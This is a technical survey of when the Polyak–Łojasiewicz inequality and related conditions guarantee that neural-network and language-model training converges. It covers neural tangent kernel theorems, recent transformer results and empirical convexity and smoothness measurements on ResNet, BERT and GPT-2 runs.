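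Crossings can arise when a network has a spare hidden unit. If the activation satisfies $\sigma(0)=0$, the unit contributes nothing when either its outgoing weight is zero or its incoming weights are all zero. This gives two families of solutions that meet where both conditions hold. The crossing disappears if the other weights can already move the $n$ outputs in every direction, because $J$ then has rank $n$ whatever the spare unit's weights are. *Fast convergence to non-isolated minima* cites a 2021 theorem by Cooper that the global minima of a sufficiently over-parameterised network form a smooth surface. However, a smooth surface can still have a small PL constant. In the two-weight example, the minimisers for a nonzero target $\tau$ form a smooth hyperbola, but the lowest PL ratio on it is $2|\tau|$, so a target of 0.001 gives a constant of only 0.002.

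Singular learning theory, a branch of Bayesian statistics due to Sumio Watanabe, studies the same crossings by measuring the share of all weight settings whose loss is within a small amount $\epsilon$ of the minimum, and how fast that share shrinks with $\epsilon$. If the minimisers form a smooth surface with $k$ curved directions, the share shrinks like $\epsilon^{k/2}$. On the square where both weights lie between $-1$ and 1, the share with $|ab|\le\delta$, around the crossed lines of minimisers, is $\delta(1+\ln(1/\delta))$. The share with $|a|\le\delta$, around the single line of minimisers of $\tfrac12a^2$, is only $\delta$. For $\delta=0.01$ these shares are 5.6% and 1%, so a random search would find the crossed minimisers more easily, even though PL fails there and gradient flow can slow down.

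### Cross-entropy

So far the loss has been squared error. Cross-entropy can lack a minimiser, as it did in one-weight logistic regression. For a linear classifier, this happens whenever the training data are separable, meaning that some setting of the weights puts every example strictly on the correct side of the boundary. Scaling those weights up without limit brings the loss towards zero, but no finite weights reach it. Global PL would guarantee a minimiser, because gradient flow would have finite length and converge to one, so global PL is impossible on separable data. The same problem arises in a network whose last layer is linear once it classifies every training example correctly, because scaling up that layer's weights also brings the loss towards zero.

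For a confident prediction, cross-entropy is close to $F(w)=e^{-w}$, where the rate is easy to find. The PL ratio is $\tfrac12e^{-w}$ and tends to zero. Gradient flow satisfies $\dot w=e^{-w}$, so

$$F(t)=\frac{1}{t+1/F(0)},$$

which is about $1/t$. Each tenfold reduction in the loss takes ten times as long as the one before, and the weight itself grows only like $\log t$. Sontag (2026), in *Smooth globally PŁ functions are nonlinear least-squares*, uses this function to show how little some weakened gradient conditions imply. It satisfies $|F'|=F$ exactly, so its gradient vanishes nowhere, and still it has no minimiser.

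When the data are not separable, a logistic loss can have a minimiser and fail global PL all the same. Sontag's example has one weight $k$ and two examples, with inputs 1 and 2 and labels 0 and 1:

$$F(k)=\log(1+e^k)+\log(1+e^{-2k}).$$

In Sontag's example, the minimiser is near $k=0.42$. Far from it, the loss grows without limit but the slope never exceeds 2 in size, so the PL ratio tends to zero. This does little harm, because the ratio rises as training lowers the loss, from about 0.057 at $k=10$ to about 1.08 at the minimiser. On separable data, by contrast, the ratio vanishes as training drives the loss down.

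Sontag calls the condition in the second case semiglobal PL. It requires that, for every ceiling on the loss, the PL inequality holds with some positive constant wherever the loss is below that ceiling. The constant may shrink as the ceiling rises. The structure theorem of Boumal and colleagues remains true under this condition, but quadratic growth holds only near the minimisers. Of the other losses here, $e^{-w}$ has no such constant for any ceiling, and $\tfrac12(ab-1)^2$ has one only for ceilings below $\tfrac12$, the loss at the saddle.

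Weight decay, which adds a multiple of the squared weights to the loss, fixes one of these problems. Adding $\tfrac\gamma2w^2$ to $e^{-w}$ gives a strongly convex function with constant $\gamma$. But adding $\tfrac\gamma2(a^2+b^2)$ to the two-weight loss, with $\gamma<1$, leaves the saddle in place and replaces the hyperbola of minimisers with two isolated ones at $a=b=\pm\sqrt{1-\gamma}$.

Language-model pretraining combines several of these difficulties. Repeated text with different continuations rules out interpolation. If one token follows a given context 70% of the time and another follows it 30% of the time, no model can bring the average error at those positions below 0.61. Other contexts occur only once, and assigning a higher probability to their single continuation always lowers the error a little further. So $F^*$ is positive, and quite possibly no finite weights attain it. Its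 value is also unknown, because it depends on how much of the text the architecture could memorise, and pretraining runs usually end far from interpolation.

The PL ratio cannot be computed without knowing $F^*$, even if the gradient is exact. Using zero for $F^*$ makes the ratio too low if $F^*$ is positive. If the loss is 2.5, the gap is 2.5 when $F^*=0$ but 0.5 when $F^*=2$, so the same gradient gives ratios that differ by a factor of five.

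### A more general inequality

Theory can still give convergence rates for these losses, even though convergence is slow at crossings and under cross-entropy. Suppose that $\|\nabla F\|\ge\alpha(\delta)$, where $\delta$ is the gap and $\alpha$ is some function that is positive whenever $\delta$ is. Under gradient flow the gap falls at the rate $\|\nabla F\|^2$, so $\dot\delta\le-\alpha(\delta)^2$, and solving this inequality gives a rate for each choice of $\alpha$.

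| Lower bound $\alpha(\delta)$ on the gradient norm | Example | Guaranteed gap at time $t$ |
|---|---|---|
| $\sqrt{2\mu\delta}$ (PL) | $\tfrac12(ab-1)^2$ along a path with $\lvert a^2-b^2\rvert=\mu$ | $e^{-2\mu t}\,\delta(0)$ |
| $2^{5/4}\,\delta^{3/4}$ | $\tfrac12(ab)^2$ | $1/(8t^2)$ |
| $\delta$ | $e^{-w}$ | $1/t$ |

Scaman, Malherbe and Dos Santos took this approach in 2022 when they analyzed stochastic gradient descent under a generic Łojasiewicz condition and local smoothness. Local smoothness matters as much as the generic condition because the two-weight network has no global smoothness constant $L$. Karimi and colleagues list the 2022 paper among the works that removed the requirements of interpolation, large width and squared error from local results for neural networks.

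Cross-entropy fits this scheme well. For a prediction with score $z$ in favor of the correct label, the error is $g=\log(1+e^{-z})$, and the size of its derivative is exactly $1-e^{-g}$. With $n$ examples, let $s$ be the smallest of the $n$ singular values of the Jacobian $J$, which measures how well the weights can move the outputs in the hardest direction. The example with the largest error has an error of at least $F$, so

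$$\|\nabla F\|\ge\frac{s}{n}\left(1-e^{-F}\right).$$

As long as $s$ stays bounded away from zero, this rules out bad stationary points and gives a convergence rate of order $1/t$ once the loss is small. The local theorems for wide networks are meant to establish that $s$ does stay bounded away from zero.

The generic inequality cannot hold over the whole loss of an ordinary network either. It still requires a non-zero gradient wherever the loss is above its minimum, and the saddle at $a=b=0$ violates that for every choice of $\alpha$. In 1998, Kurdyka proved a version that holds very widely. As Purdue University's *Proof of KL Convergence (Smooth Case)* explains, it covers every function definable in an o-minimal structure, a class that excludes infinitely fast oscillation and includes ReLU and squared error. But Kurdyka's inequality compares the loss with its value at a nearby stationary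 point, not with $F^*$. Near the saddle of the two-weight network, that value is $\tfrac12$, so the inequality can be used to show that a run converges there, but not that the run has fitted the data.

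## Where theorems establish the PL inequality for neural networks

To prove through the PL inequality that training fits the data, a theorem must show that the squared gradient norm is at least a constant multiple of the training loss at every point the run visits. For squared error, the constant comes from the smallest eigenvalue of the neural tangent kernel, the matrix of inner products between the network's output gradients on the training examples. Most convergence theorems for neural networks show that this eigenvalue is positive at initialization, and that training reaches a solution before the weights move far enough to bring it close to zero.

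### The neural tangent kernel

Let $f(\theta)$ be the vector of the model's outputs on the $n$ training examples, $y$ the vector of targets and $r=f(\theta)-y$ the vector of residuals. The squared-error loss is $F=\|r\|^2/(2n)$. By the chain rule its gradient is $J^\top r/n$, where $J$ is the Jacobian of the outputs, so

$$\tfrac12\|\nabla F\|^2=\frac{r^\top K r}{2n^2}\ge\frac{\lambda_{\min}(K)}{n}\,F,\qquad K=JJ^\top.$$

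$K$ is the neural tangent kernel, which Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler introduced in 2018. This $n\times n$ matrix has entries $K_{ij}$ equal to the inner product of the gradients of outputs $i$ and $j$, and $\lambda_{\min}(K)$ is its smallest eigenvalue. Wherever $\lambda_{\min}(K)\ge n\mu$, the PL inequality holds with constant $\mu$ and zero in place of $F^*$. Liu, Zhu and Belkin call this version PL* in *Loss landscapes and optimization in over-parameterized non-linear systems and neural networks* (2020). Where PL* holds, every stationary point has zero loss. In the two-weight network, $K$ is the single number $a^2+b^2$, the same as the earlier PL ratio.

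Under gradient flow the residuals obey $\dot r=-Kr/n$, so $K_{ij}$ measures how strongly the error on example $j$ moves the output on example $i$. Suppose that two examples have nearly the same input and

$$K=\begin{pmatrix}1&0.99\\0.99&1\end{pmatrix},$$

with eigenvalues 1.99 and 0.01. If both outputs are too low by the same amount, the error shrinks at rate 0.995. If one is too low and the other too high, it shrinks at rate 0.005, because almost every change that helps one example hurts the other. With identical inputs the smaller eigenvalue is exactly zero, and no amount of training separates the two outputs. Any theorem that relies on $\lambda_{\min}(K)$ therefore needs training inputs that the network can tell apart.

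### Staying where the kernel is positive

A positive kernel at the starting point proves the inequality only there and very close by. The rest of the argument has to keep the run inside a region where the kernel stays positive. Suppose PL* holds with constant $\mu$ throughout a ball of radius $R$ around $\theta_0$. As the proof of quadratic growth showed, gradient flow then travels a distance of at most $\sqrt{2F(\theta_0)/\mu}$. If this is less than $R$, that is, if

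$$F(\theta_0)<\tfrac12\mu R^2,$$

the flow never reaches the edge of the ball, and it converges to a point inside with zero loss. Chatterjee (2022), in *Convergence of gradient descent for deep neural networks*, proves this, and a version for gradient descent with small enough steps. His criterion does not assume that the ball contains a minimiser. The theorem proves that it does.

When the two-weight network starts at $a=0$, $b=3$, the loss is $\tfrac12$. Every point within distance 0.5 is at least 2.5 from the origin, so $\mu=6.25$ and $\tfrac12\mu R^2$ is about 0.78. This exceeds the loss, so the criterion holds, even though the Hessian at the starting point has a negative eigenvalue. At $a=0$, $b=1$ the loss is also $\tfrac12$, but $\tfrac12(1-R)^2R^2$ never exceeds $1/32$, so no radius satisfies the criterion. Gradient flow still converges from there because $|a^2-b^2|$ stays at 1. When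 $a=0$, the criterion holds exactly when $|b|>2$. Increasing $|b|$ makes the kernel larger but leaves the output at zero and the loss unchanged.

### What width contributes

Adding hidden units has a similar effect. Put $m$ two-weight networks side by side and scale the sum:

$$f=\frac1{\sqrt m}\sum_{j=1}^m a_jb_j,\qquad K=\frac1m\sum_{j=1}^m(a_j^2+b_j^2)=\frac{\|\theta\|^2}{m}.$$

If the weights start as independent standard normal numbers, $K$ is close to 2 for large $m$ and the output is of order 1. Moving the weights by a distance $R$ changes $\sqrt K$ by at most $R/\sqrt m$. Take $K=2$ and $F=\tfrac12$ at the start. The criterion becomes

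$$\left(\sqrt2-\frac{R}{\sqrt m}\right)R>1,$$

and some $R$ satisfies it whenever $m>4$. With 10,000 units, $R=0.72$ is enough. Spread over 20,000 weights, that is a typical change of at most 0.005 in weights whose typical size is 1, and $\sqrt K$ stays above 1.40 throughout. A wide network can change its output substantially through many tiny adjustments, none of which alters the kernel much.

Liu and colleagues apply the same mechanism to general wide networks with a linear output layer. In a ball of fixed radius around a random start, the second derivatives of the outputs are of order $1/\sqrt m$, ignoring logarithmic factors, so the smallest eigenvalue of $K$ changes by at most that order. They also cover networks that apply a nonlinear function to the output. The kernels of these networks can change substantially, but applying a well-behaved function to the outputs preserves PL*.

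It remains to show that $K$ is positive at the start, which depends on the data. In 2019, Du and colleagues proved linear convergence for two-layer ReLU networks, provided that no two training inputs are parallel. The width they require grows like $n^6$, which is $10^{18}$ hidden units for 1,000 examples, and other factors raise it further. Allen-Zhu and colleagues extended the analysis to deep networks the same year, again with a width polynomial in the number of examples. Later proofs require less width, but according to Chatterjee, much of this literature still assumes that the width grows at least linearly with $n$.

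A counting argument by Liu and colleagues suggests that such widths are an artefact of the proofs. For $d$ weights and $n$ outputs with $d>n$, they expect the set where $K$ is singular to have dimension $n-1$, which is small compared with $d$. In the two-weight network, this set is just the origin. PL* with some small constant should then hold over most of the space. The argument is a heuristic for generic functions and gives no value for the constant.

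Another drawback of great width is that if the kernel hardly changes, the network is almost a linear function of its weights, and training fits the data by recombining features that were there at random initialisation. These theorems explain how a network can reach zero training loss, but not how it learns useful internal features.

### Networks of fixed width

Chatterjee applies his criterion to networks whose width and depth do not grow with the data, but the $n$ training inputs must be linearly independent, so the input dimension must be at least $n$. With 4,096-dimensional inputs, for example, there could be at most 4,096 training examples. The activations must be smooth and strictly increasing, with $\sigma(0)=0$, and the output is a single number.

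The proof uses only the first layer's share of the kernel. Let $q_k(x)$ be the rate at which the output changes with the input to hidden unit $k$ of that layer. The first layer then contributes

$$\sum_k q_k(x_i)\,q_k(x_j)\;x_i\cdot x_j$$

to $K_{ij}$. If there are $m$ first-layer units and every $q_k(x_i)$ is at least $q>0$, the smallest eigenvalue of $K$ is at least $mq^2$ times the smallest eigenvalue of the matrix of inner products $x_i\cdot x_j$. Linear independence makes that last eigenvalue positive. To keep $q$ positive as well, Chatterjee starts with zero first-layer weights, strictly positive weights in the later hidden layers and large positive weights in the output layer. Weights of mixed sign could cancel and make $q$ arbitrarily small. As in the two-weight network started at $a=0$ and large $b$, the output at the start is zero however large the last layer is, so enlarging that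 layer increases $\mu$ and leaves $F(\theta_0)$ alone.

The theorem's guarantee is much weaker for ordinary random initialisation. It guarantees convergence on an event of positive probability, which requires all the weights after the first layer to fall between $2M$ and $3M$ for some $M\ge1$. For two hidden layers of five units and the standard scale of random weights, 30 weights would each have to land more than four standard deviations above zero, so the event has probability below $10^{-160}$. The event's probability is only a lower bound on the chance of convergence, and real runs converge far more often.

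Chatterjee also tested the positive initialization on small synthetic problems with networks of that size. With it, the loss fell at a linear rate over several orders of magnitude, while runs from standard Gaussian weights did not reliably reach zero loss. The positive initialization used second-layer weights of 0.5 and output weights of 1. For those second-layer weights, the theorem's explicit threshold for the output weights is above 1.25, so the initialization worked outside the range the theorem covers.

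Controlling the weight matrices directly can also keep the kernel positive. Wang, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *PC Layer*, prove that gradient descent converges geometrically to a global minimum for certain deep linear networks if the singular values of every layer stay within fixed positive bounds. In the two-weight network, for example, $a^2+b^2$ cannot approach zero if neither weight does. They also built a layer that raises small singular values during training. With it, a Llama model with a billion weights reached the same loss on half as many tokens under the AdamW optimiser, and on about 12% fewer under Muon. These results are evidence that the method is useful for training, but the theorem does not extend to Llama, which has attention and nonlinear layers.

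Aich, Aich and Wade (2025), in *From Sublinear to Linear*, start from a region around the initial weights whose existence requires a width that grows with the cube of the depth and not with the number of examples. They write $\lambda_0$ for the smallest eigenvalue of $K/n$ at the start and assume that $K/n$ changes by at most $L_\Theta$ per unit of distance. If the region has radius $\rho$, PL holds inside it with constant

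$$\mu=\lambda_0-L_\Theta\,\rho,$$

as long as this is positive. Positivity of $\lambda_0$ is itself an assumption, and it still requires at least as many weights as examples.

The revised paper also assumes that the iterates stay in the region. An earlier theorem about these regions proved that they do, but for a step size that shrinks over time, and it gave only a sublinear rate. The linear rate needs a fixed step size, and nothing in the construction then keeps the iterates from leaving. One of the revised paper's runs, at width 1,024, left the regime that the theorem describes, but stayed in it once the step size was halved. Chatterjee's inequality could guarantee that the iterates stay in the region for small enough steps, but only where the initial loss is below $\tfrac12\mu\rho^2$.

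### Stochastic gradients

Stochastic gradient descent can leave a good region by bad luck, because a few unrepresentative examples in a row may carry it across the edge. Under interpolation one can bound the risk. Suppose each example's error $\ell_i$ is non-negative and $L$-smooth. Then $\|\nabla\ell_i\|^2\le2L\ell_i$, so a step of size $\eta$ on one random example has an expected squared length of at most $2L\eta^2F$. If PL* holds with constant $\mu$ and $\eta\le\mu/L^2$, the expected loss shrinks by a factor of $1-\eta\mu$ or better at each step inside the ball. Adding up the expected step lengths gives

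$$\text{expected distance}\le\frac{2\sqrt{2L\,F(\theta_0)}}{\mu},$$

and by Markov's inequality the probability of leaving a ball of radius $R$ is at most this distance divided by $R$. The bound has $\mu$ in the denominator where gradient flow had $\sqrt\mu$, so for small $\mu$ the stochastic method needs a much larger ball. If the model cannot interpolate, the noise does not vanish near the solution, and a run with fixed steps may eventually leave any bounded region.

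For this reason, results on stochastic gradients usually hold only with some probability. An and Lu prove local convergence with positive probability, assuming a local Łojasiewicz inequality and, as Aich and colleagues note, a further condition on the local shape of the loss. *Convergence of continuous-time stochastic gradient descent with applications to deep neural networks* (2024) extends Chatterjee's criterion to an idealised, continuous-time form of stochastic gradient descent. It does not show that the resulting condition holds for the wide class of deep networks that Chatterjee's theorem covers.

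### Transformer theorems of 2026

Recent theorems apply the kernel argument to heavily idealised transformers. In these models, depth is a continuous variable, so a differential equation replaces the stack of layers. A mean-field limit also replaces the attention heads in each layer with a probability distribution over all possible heads. Training then changes this distribution instead of a finite list of weights.

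*Training Infinitely Deep and Wide Transformers* (Barboni, de Hoop and colleagues, 2026) and *A Mean-Field Theory of Transformers* (Liu and Herty, 2026) prove convergence for deep models of this kind. *A First-Order Mean Field Control Analysis of Transformer Layers under Cross-Entropy Training* (Huan and Yuan, 2026) keeps a finite set of weights at each depth and uses cross-entropy, the loss used to train language models.

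| Result | Model | Loss | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barboni and colleagues | infinitely deep, attention only | squared error is the main example | kernel positive at the start, very small initial loss |
| Liu and Herty, deep model | infinitely deep, infinitely many heads | squared error | kernel positive at the start and stable nearby, small initial loss |
| Liu and Herty, one layer | one attention layer, infinitely many heads | convex in the output | noise in training, a log-Sobolev inequality |
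| Huan and Yuan | continuous depth, attention and feed-forward | cross-entropy | the PL inequality itself, for convergence |

Barboni and colleagues go furthest in justifying their kernel assumption. They show that for finite sets of tokens drawn at random from a continuous distribution, the kernel is positive with probability one at suitable starting points. The harder condition to meet is the one on the initial loss, which must satisfy

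$$F(\theta_0)<C\,\frac{\lambda_0^3}{N^3},$$

where $\lambda_0$ measures the kernel at the start, $N$ is the number of training sequences and $C$ is a constant without a stated value. For 1,000 sequences, $N^3$ is a billion. In the starting points they study most closely, the value matrices are zero, so every layer passes its tokens on unchanged and the initial loss is just the squared distance between inputs and targets. The theorem then applies only if the targets are already extremely close to the inputs.

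Liu and Herty's theorem for deep transformers covers less than its statement suggests. The proof is for a single input sequence, whose final tokens are averaged and compared with one target vector. It assumes that the lowest loss is zero and that the kernel is stable, whereas Barboni and colleagues prove the kernel's stability.

Their theorem for a single layer differs in that it holds from every starting point. With one layer, the output is a linear function of the distribution of heads, so a loss that is convex in the output is also convex in that distribution. Training with noise of strength $\beta$ minimises the loss plus $\beta$ times an entropy term, and the log-Sobolev inequality does for this combined objective what PL does for an ordinary loss. A strong enough penalty on large weights guarantees the log-Sobolev inequality. Cross-entropy with a fixed linear readout is convex in the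 output, so the theorem can cover it. However, the convergence rate is proportional to $\beta$ times the log-Sobolev constant, and recovering the loss without the entropy term requires letting $\beta$ go to zero. Adding a second layer destroys the convexity. Liu and Herty say it is an open problem whether deep transformers converge from every starting point or whether depth creates bad local minima.

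The theorem of Barboni and colleagues does not transfer to cross-entropy, because their proof needs a loss that satisfies PL as a function of the model's output. Huan and Yuan treat cross-entropy, but they say that their convergence results depend on conditions such as PL and do not follow from the architecture. Their unconditional results concern how closely a finite stack of layers approximates the continuous model and how closely the average loss on a sample matches the loss on the whole population.

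Cross-entropy also weakens the argument that keeps the run in a ball. The earlier lower bound $\|\nabla F\|\ge\frac sn(1-e^{-F})$ applies to language models if the score of a correct next token with probability $p$ is its log-odds, $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, and $s$ is the smallest singular value of the Jacobian of these log-odds. Under gradient flow, the distance travelled while the loss falls from $F_0$ to $\varepsilon$ is the integral of $1/\|\nabla F\|$ over the loss, which is at most

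$$\frac ns\,\log\frac{e^{F_0}-1}{e^{\varepsilon}-1}.$$

Each tenfold reduction in a small loss can add about $2.3\,n/s$ to the distance. A positive kernel on a ball can therefore guarantee a low cross-entropy, but never a cross-entropy of zero.

### Counting tokens against weights

Whatever one assumes about width or initialisation, the kernel argument needs at least as many weights as $K$ has rows, because $J$ has only $d$ columns and the rank of $K$ therefore cannot exceed $d$, the number of weights. Liu and colleagues treat each output on each example as one equation in the weights. A language model outputs a score for every vocabulary entry at every position, so $K$ has one row for each pairing of a training token with a vocabulary entry.

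For a model with 7 billion weights, $10^{12}$ training tokens and a vocabulary of 100,000, $K$ has $10^{17}$ rows but a rank of at most $7\times10^9$, so it is singular. Using only the log-odds of the correct token reduces $K$ to one row per training token, but even then at most 0.7% of its eigenvalues can be non-zero. The smallest eigenvalue is therefore zero at every setting of the weights, and the lower bound on the gradient's squared length is zero too. This argument cannot prove that pretraining reaches zero loss, which is impossible anyway because some contexts recur in the data with different continuations.

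Yet PL may still hold relative to the lowest loss that the model can attain. Consider one weight $w$ that predicts the same number for two examples with targets 0 and 2. The loss is

$$F(w)=\tfrac14\left(w^2+(w-2)^2\right)=\tfrac12(w-1)^2+\tfrac12.$$

$K$ is the $2\times2$ matrix of ones, so it is singular. Zero loss is impossible, but the gap $F-F^*$ is $\tfrac12(w-1)^2$ and PL holds with $\mu=1$. The singular direction of $K$ corresponds to the disagreement between the two targets, which no choice of $w$ can reduce and which $F^*$ already includes.

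If both targets are 1, the loss is $\tfrac12(w-1)^2$ and reaches zero, and it satisfies even PL* with $\mu=1$, although $K$ has not changed. Liu and colleagues state that systems with more equations than weights never satisfy PL*. That holds for the kernel test, which has to work for every possible vector of residuals, but not for the loss with particular targets. The gradient depends on $K$ only through the Rayleigh quotient

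$$\frac{r^\top Kr}{\|r\|^2},$$

and this can stay large when the residuals avoid the directions in which $K$ is small.

In a NeurIPS 2022 paper, Robin, Scaman and Lelarge based a convergence analysis on this quotient. The analysis doesn't require the number of parameters to tend to infinity or the number of examples to be finite, so it can apply even to the loss on the whole data distribution. But it requires a proof for each model that the residuals stay away from the bad directions. This is easiest to prove when the model can represent the target function exactly, as with the two equal targets, but exact representation isn't guaranteed for natural text.

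For a linear model, adjusting the weights can remove only part of the residuals. Because $K$ is constant, that part shrinks at a rate set by the smallest non-zero eigenvalue of $K$, and PL holds relative to $F^*$. In a neural network, the directions in which the weights can move the outputs change during training, so the residuals no longer split into fixed removable and irremovable parts.

Guarantees are more plausible close to a minimum. Liu and colleagues expect a model with fewer weights than equations to have isolated minima with a positive definite Hessian, which would give local strong convexity. A transformer's minima instead come in continuous families, however much data there is, because multiplying an attention head's query matrix by an invertible matrix and its key matrix by the matching inverse leaves the attention scores unchanged. Local PL can still hold if the Hessian has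 positive curvature in every direction perpendicular to these families. None of the theorems above establishes this curvature condition for a trained language model, or shows that the minimum training approaches is global.

Liu and colleagues also propose a relaxed condition for models that are almost over-parameterised. It requires PL* only while the loss is above some threshold. Pretraining might satisfy this condition if the run stops before the shortage of weights matters. With 143 training tokens per weight, however, $\lambda_{\min}(K)$ is zero from the first step, so a proof of the relaxed condition would have to use the actual residuals.

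### Fine-tuning on small datasets

Fine-tuning the same model on a small dataset involves far fewer rows than weights. A thousand responses of 200 tokens each give 200,000 rows, one for the log-odds of each correct token, against 7 billion weights. These dimensions allow $K$ to have full rank. A pretrained model may also have a low initial loss on the new data, which makes the condition $F(\theta_0)<\tfrac12\mu R^2$ easier to satisfy for squared error and reduces the distance bound for cross-entropy.

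Conflicting examples can still drive $\lambda_{\min}(K)$ to zero. If two responses to the same prompt begin with different tokens, training pushes the combined probability of those tokens towards one. Their log-odds then approach exact opposites, so two rows of the Jacobian become linearly dependent in the limit.

The wide-network theorems do not settle even the favourable case, because their proofs that the kernel $K$ is positive rely on random weights, and pretrained weights are not random. One can compute $K$ for a particular model and a small dataset and check $\lambda_{\min}(K)$ at the starting weights. But a proof also needs a bound on how fast $K$ changes throughout a ball around those weights, which measurements at individual points do not provide.

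Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a common fine-tuning method, reduces the number of trainable weights and therefore the largest possible rank of $K$. It freezes each pretrained matrix $W$ and trains a correction $BA$, where $B$ has only a few columns and $A$ equally few rows. Training usually starts with $B=0$ and a random $A$. The correction has the same product structure as the two-weight network, started on an axis, with a saddle where both factors are zero. At the start, the outputs do not depend on $A$ to first order, so only $B$ contributes to the kernel, and the size of $A$ determines how large that contribution is. With rank 8 on 64 square matrices of width 4,096, $B$ has about 2.1 million entries in total. A dataset of 200,000 tokens therefore passes the rank count at the start, but one of 10 million does not.

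Some evidence suggests that fine-tuning can behave as the kernel theory describes. *A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning* (Malladi et al., 2023) reports experiments on 14 language tasks, in which fine-tuning often follows kernel dynamics if a prompt turns the task into predicting a missing word, which resembles the model's pretraining task. *LoRA Training in the NTK Regime has No Spurious Local Minima* (Jang, Lee and Ryu, 2024) assumes that the model is linear in the correction $BA$ and proves that bad local minima disappear once the rank of the correction is of the order of the square root of the number of data points. For 1,000 examples with a single output each, that is a rank of a few dozen. If each of 200,000 tokens counts as a data point, it is several hundred, far above the rank of 8 in the example.

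## What measurements along real training runs find

No one has proved that the pretraining loss of a real language model is convex or satisfies the PL inequality. Researchers can still train a model, record its losses and gradients, and check whether the convexity and PL inequalities hold at the points along the run.

Checking a global assumption along a training run can refute it but never confirm it. For example, two points are enough to show that a loss is not convex, but no number of points can prove convexity. A convergence proof usually needs its key inequality only at the points the run visits, so it makes sense to measure that inequality directly. In the two-weight network, for instance, PL fails globally but holds along almost every path, with a constant that depends on the path. If the inequality a proof needs fails along a run, every assumption that implies it must also be false,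 so switching to another such assumption will not repair the proof.

Tran, Zhang and Cutkosky (2024), in *Empirical Tests of Optimization Assumptions in Deep Learning*, based several measurements on this principle. They trained the image classifier ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, and the language models BERT and GPT-2 on large text collections. They ran each task once with stochastic gradient descent plus momentum and once with AdamW, the usual optimiser for language models, which divides each weight's step by a running estimate of the size of its gradient.

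### Convexity along the path

Write $\ell_t$ for the loss on the batch of examples drawn at step $t$, and $\phi$ for some reference point. The convexity gap is

$$\ell_t(\theta_t)-\ell_t(\phi)-\langle\nabla\ell_t(\theta_t),\,\theta_t-\phi\rangle.$$

A convex loss lies above its tangent planes, so the gap is never positive. Tran and colleagues took the previous iterate $\theta_{t-1}$ as the reference point and averaged the gap over many steps. On least squares and logistic regression, which are convex, the gap was never positive.

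The convexity ratio covers longer distances. The standard proof for convex losses bounds the sum of the inner products $\langle\nabla F(\theta_t),\theta_t-\theta^*\rangle$ over a run, and then uses convexity to conclude that the sum of the loss gaps is no larger. The ratio compares the two sums:

$$\frac{\sum_t\langle\nabla F(\theta_t),\,\theta_t-\theta^*\rangle}{\sum_t\left(F(\theta_t)-F(\theta^*)\right)}.$$

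For a convex loss, the ratio is at least 1. If the ratio is some $K$ between 0 and 1, the proof still works, but its bound is $1/K$ times larger. If the ratio is negative, the proof gives no bound. Tran and colleagues used the final weights of an earlier training run as $\theta^*$.

| Task | Average convexity gap between consecutive iterates | Convexity ratio |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | negative, as for a convex loss | consistent with convexity for AdamW, above 0.5 for momentum |
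| BERT | changes sign repeatedly | between 0.1 and 1 |
| GPT-2 | negative, as for a convex loss | negative |
| ImageNet | positive | a lack of convexity similar to GPT-2's |

The convex proof therefore still holds on CIFAR-10 with a bound at most twice as large, and on BERT with a bound up to ten times as large. It fails on GPT-2, the task closest to current language models.

GPT-2 looks convex from one step to the next but strongly non-convex over the whole run. Both results can hold because the convexity gap between consecutive iterates measures curvature only along the step just taken. For a step $s$ and Hessian $H$, the gap is approximately $-\tfrac12s^\top Hs$. If $H$ has eigenvalues $\lambda > 0$ and $-0.1\lambda$ in two directions, the curvature along the step is positive when at least a tenth of the step's squared length lies in the first, steeper direction. Steps tend to have large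 components in steep directions because gradients are large there, so the gap can easily fail to reflect negative curvature elsewhere.

The convexity ratio also has a weakness, because it depends on the choice of $\theta^*$. In the two-weight network, the loss at $(0.5,0.5)$ is 0.28. The ratio there is 1.33 if the reference point is the minimiser $(1,1)$, but $-4$ if it is $(-1,-1)$, where the loss is also zero. A large network has a vast number of equivalent minimisers, because swapping hidden units leaves the loss unchanged, and an earlier run may not end at the one nearest to the current run.

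For gradient descent with a fixed step size $\eta$, one can work out exactly what the sign of the ratio means. Expanding the squared distance to any reference point $\phi$ and adding up the steps gives

$$\eta\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\langle\nabla F(\theta_t),\theta_t-\phi\rangle=\tfrac12\Big(\|\theta_0-\phi\|^2-\|\theta_T-\phi\|^2+\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\|\theta_{t+1}-\theta_t\|^2\Big).$$

If the left side is negative, the run finished farther from $\phi$ than it started. If $\phi$ is the run's own endpoint, the second term on the right vanishes and the sum is positive for every loss function, convex or not. So the test is too easy with the run's own endpoint, and with another run's endpoint it can fail merely because the two runs went to different places. The identity is exact only for plain gradient descent with full gradients, but the same ambiguity affects the GPT-2 result. That result shows that the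 convex proof does not work with the chosen $\theta^*$, but the proof might work with a nearer minimiser.

### Smoothness and overshooting

To estimate the smoothness constant, Tran and colleagues compared the gradients of one batch at two consecutive iterates:

$$\frac{\|\nabla\ell_t(\theta_t)-\nabla\ell_t(\theta_{t-1})\|}{\|\theta_t-\theta_{t-1}\|}.$$

Each such quotient is a lower bound on the smoothness constant $L$ of that batch's loss, since $L$ must bound the quotient for every pair of points. The estimates stayed bounded over each run but were often between $10^3$ and $10^6$. At $L=10^6$, the descent lemma applies to gradient descent only for step sizes up to $2\times10^{-6}$.

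The estimates also depended on the training schedule. When the step size fell towards zero at the end of a run, the smoothness estimate rose. With a constant step size, the estimate in most runs dropped rapidly, rose steadily, then levelled off. In two smaller networks, where computing the Hessian was practical, the estimate followed the true sharpness closely. So the measured $L$ depends partly on the step size, although the theorems treat $L$ as a fixed property of the loss that is used to choose the step size.

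Their last measurement concerns the descent lemma itself. The update correlation is

$$\langle\nabla\ell_{t+1}(\theta_{t+1}),\,\theta_{t+1}-\theta_t\rangle,$$

the slope at the new point in the direction of the step that led there. The new batch matters. The old batch determined the step, so its gradient would make the step look better than it is. A fresh batch gives an unbiased estimate of the slope of the full loss. A negative value means that the loss is still falling in that direction. A positive value means that the step has gone past the lowest point along its line.

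The update correlation was negative on average in the convex experiments and positive in nearly all of the deep-learning ones. The exception was GPT-2 trained on the Pile, a text collection, but its correlation also became positive when Tran and colleagues shuffled the data or used another collection. Morchdi, Zhou and colleagues report in *Exploring Gradient Oscillation in Deep Neural Network Training* that, under gradient descent, gradients at adjacent steps have a strong negative correlation and much of the progress comes from these oscillating gradients. For plain gradient descent, this negative correlation is equivalent to a positive update correlation, because the step is $-\eta$ times the old gradient.

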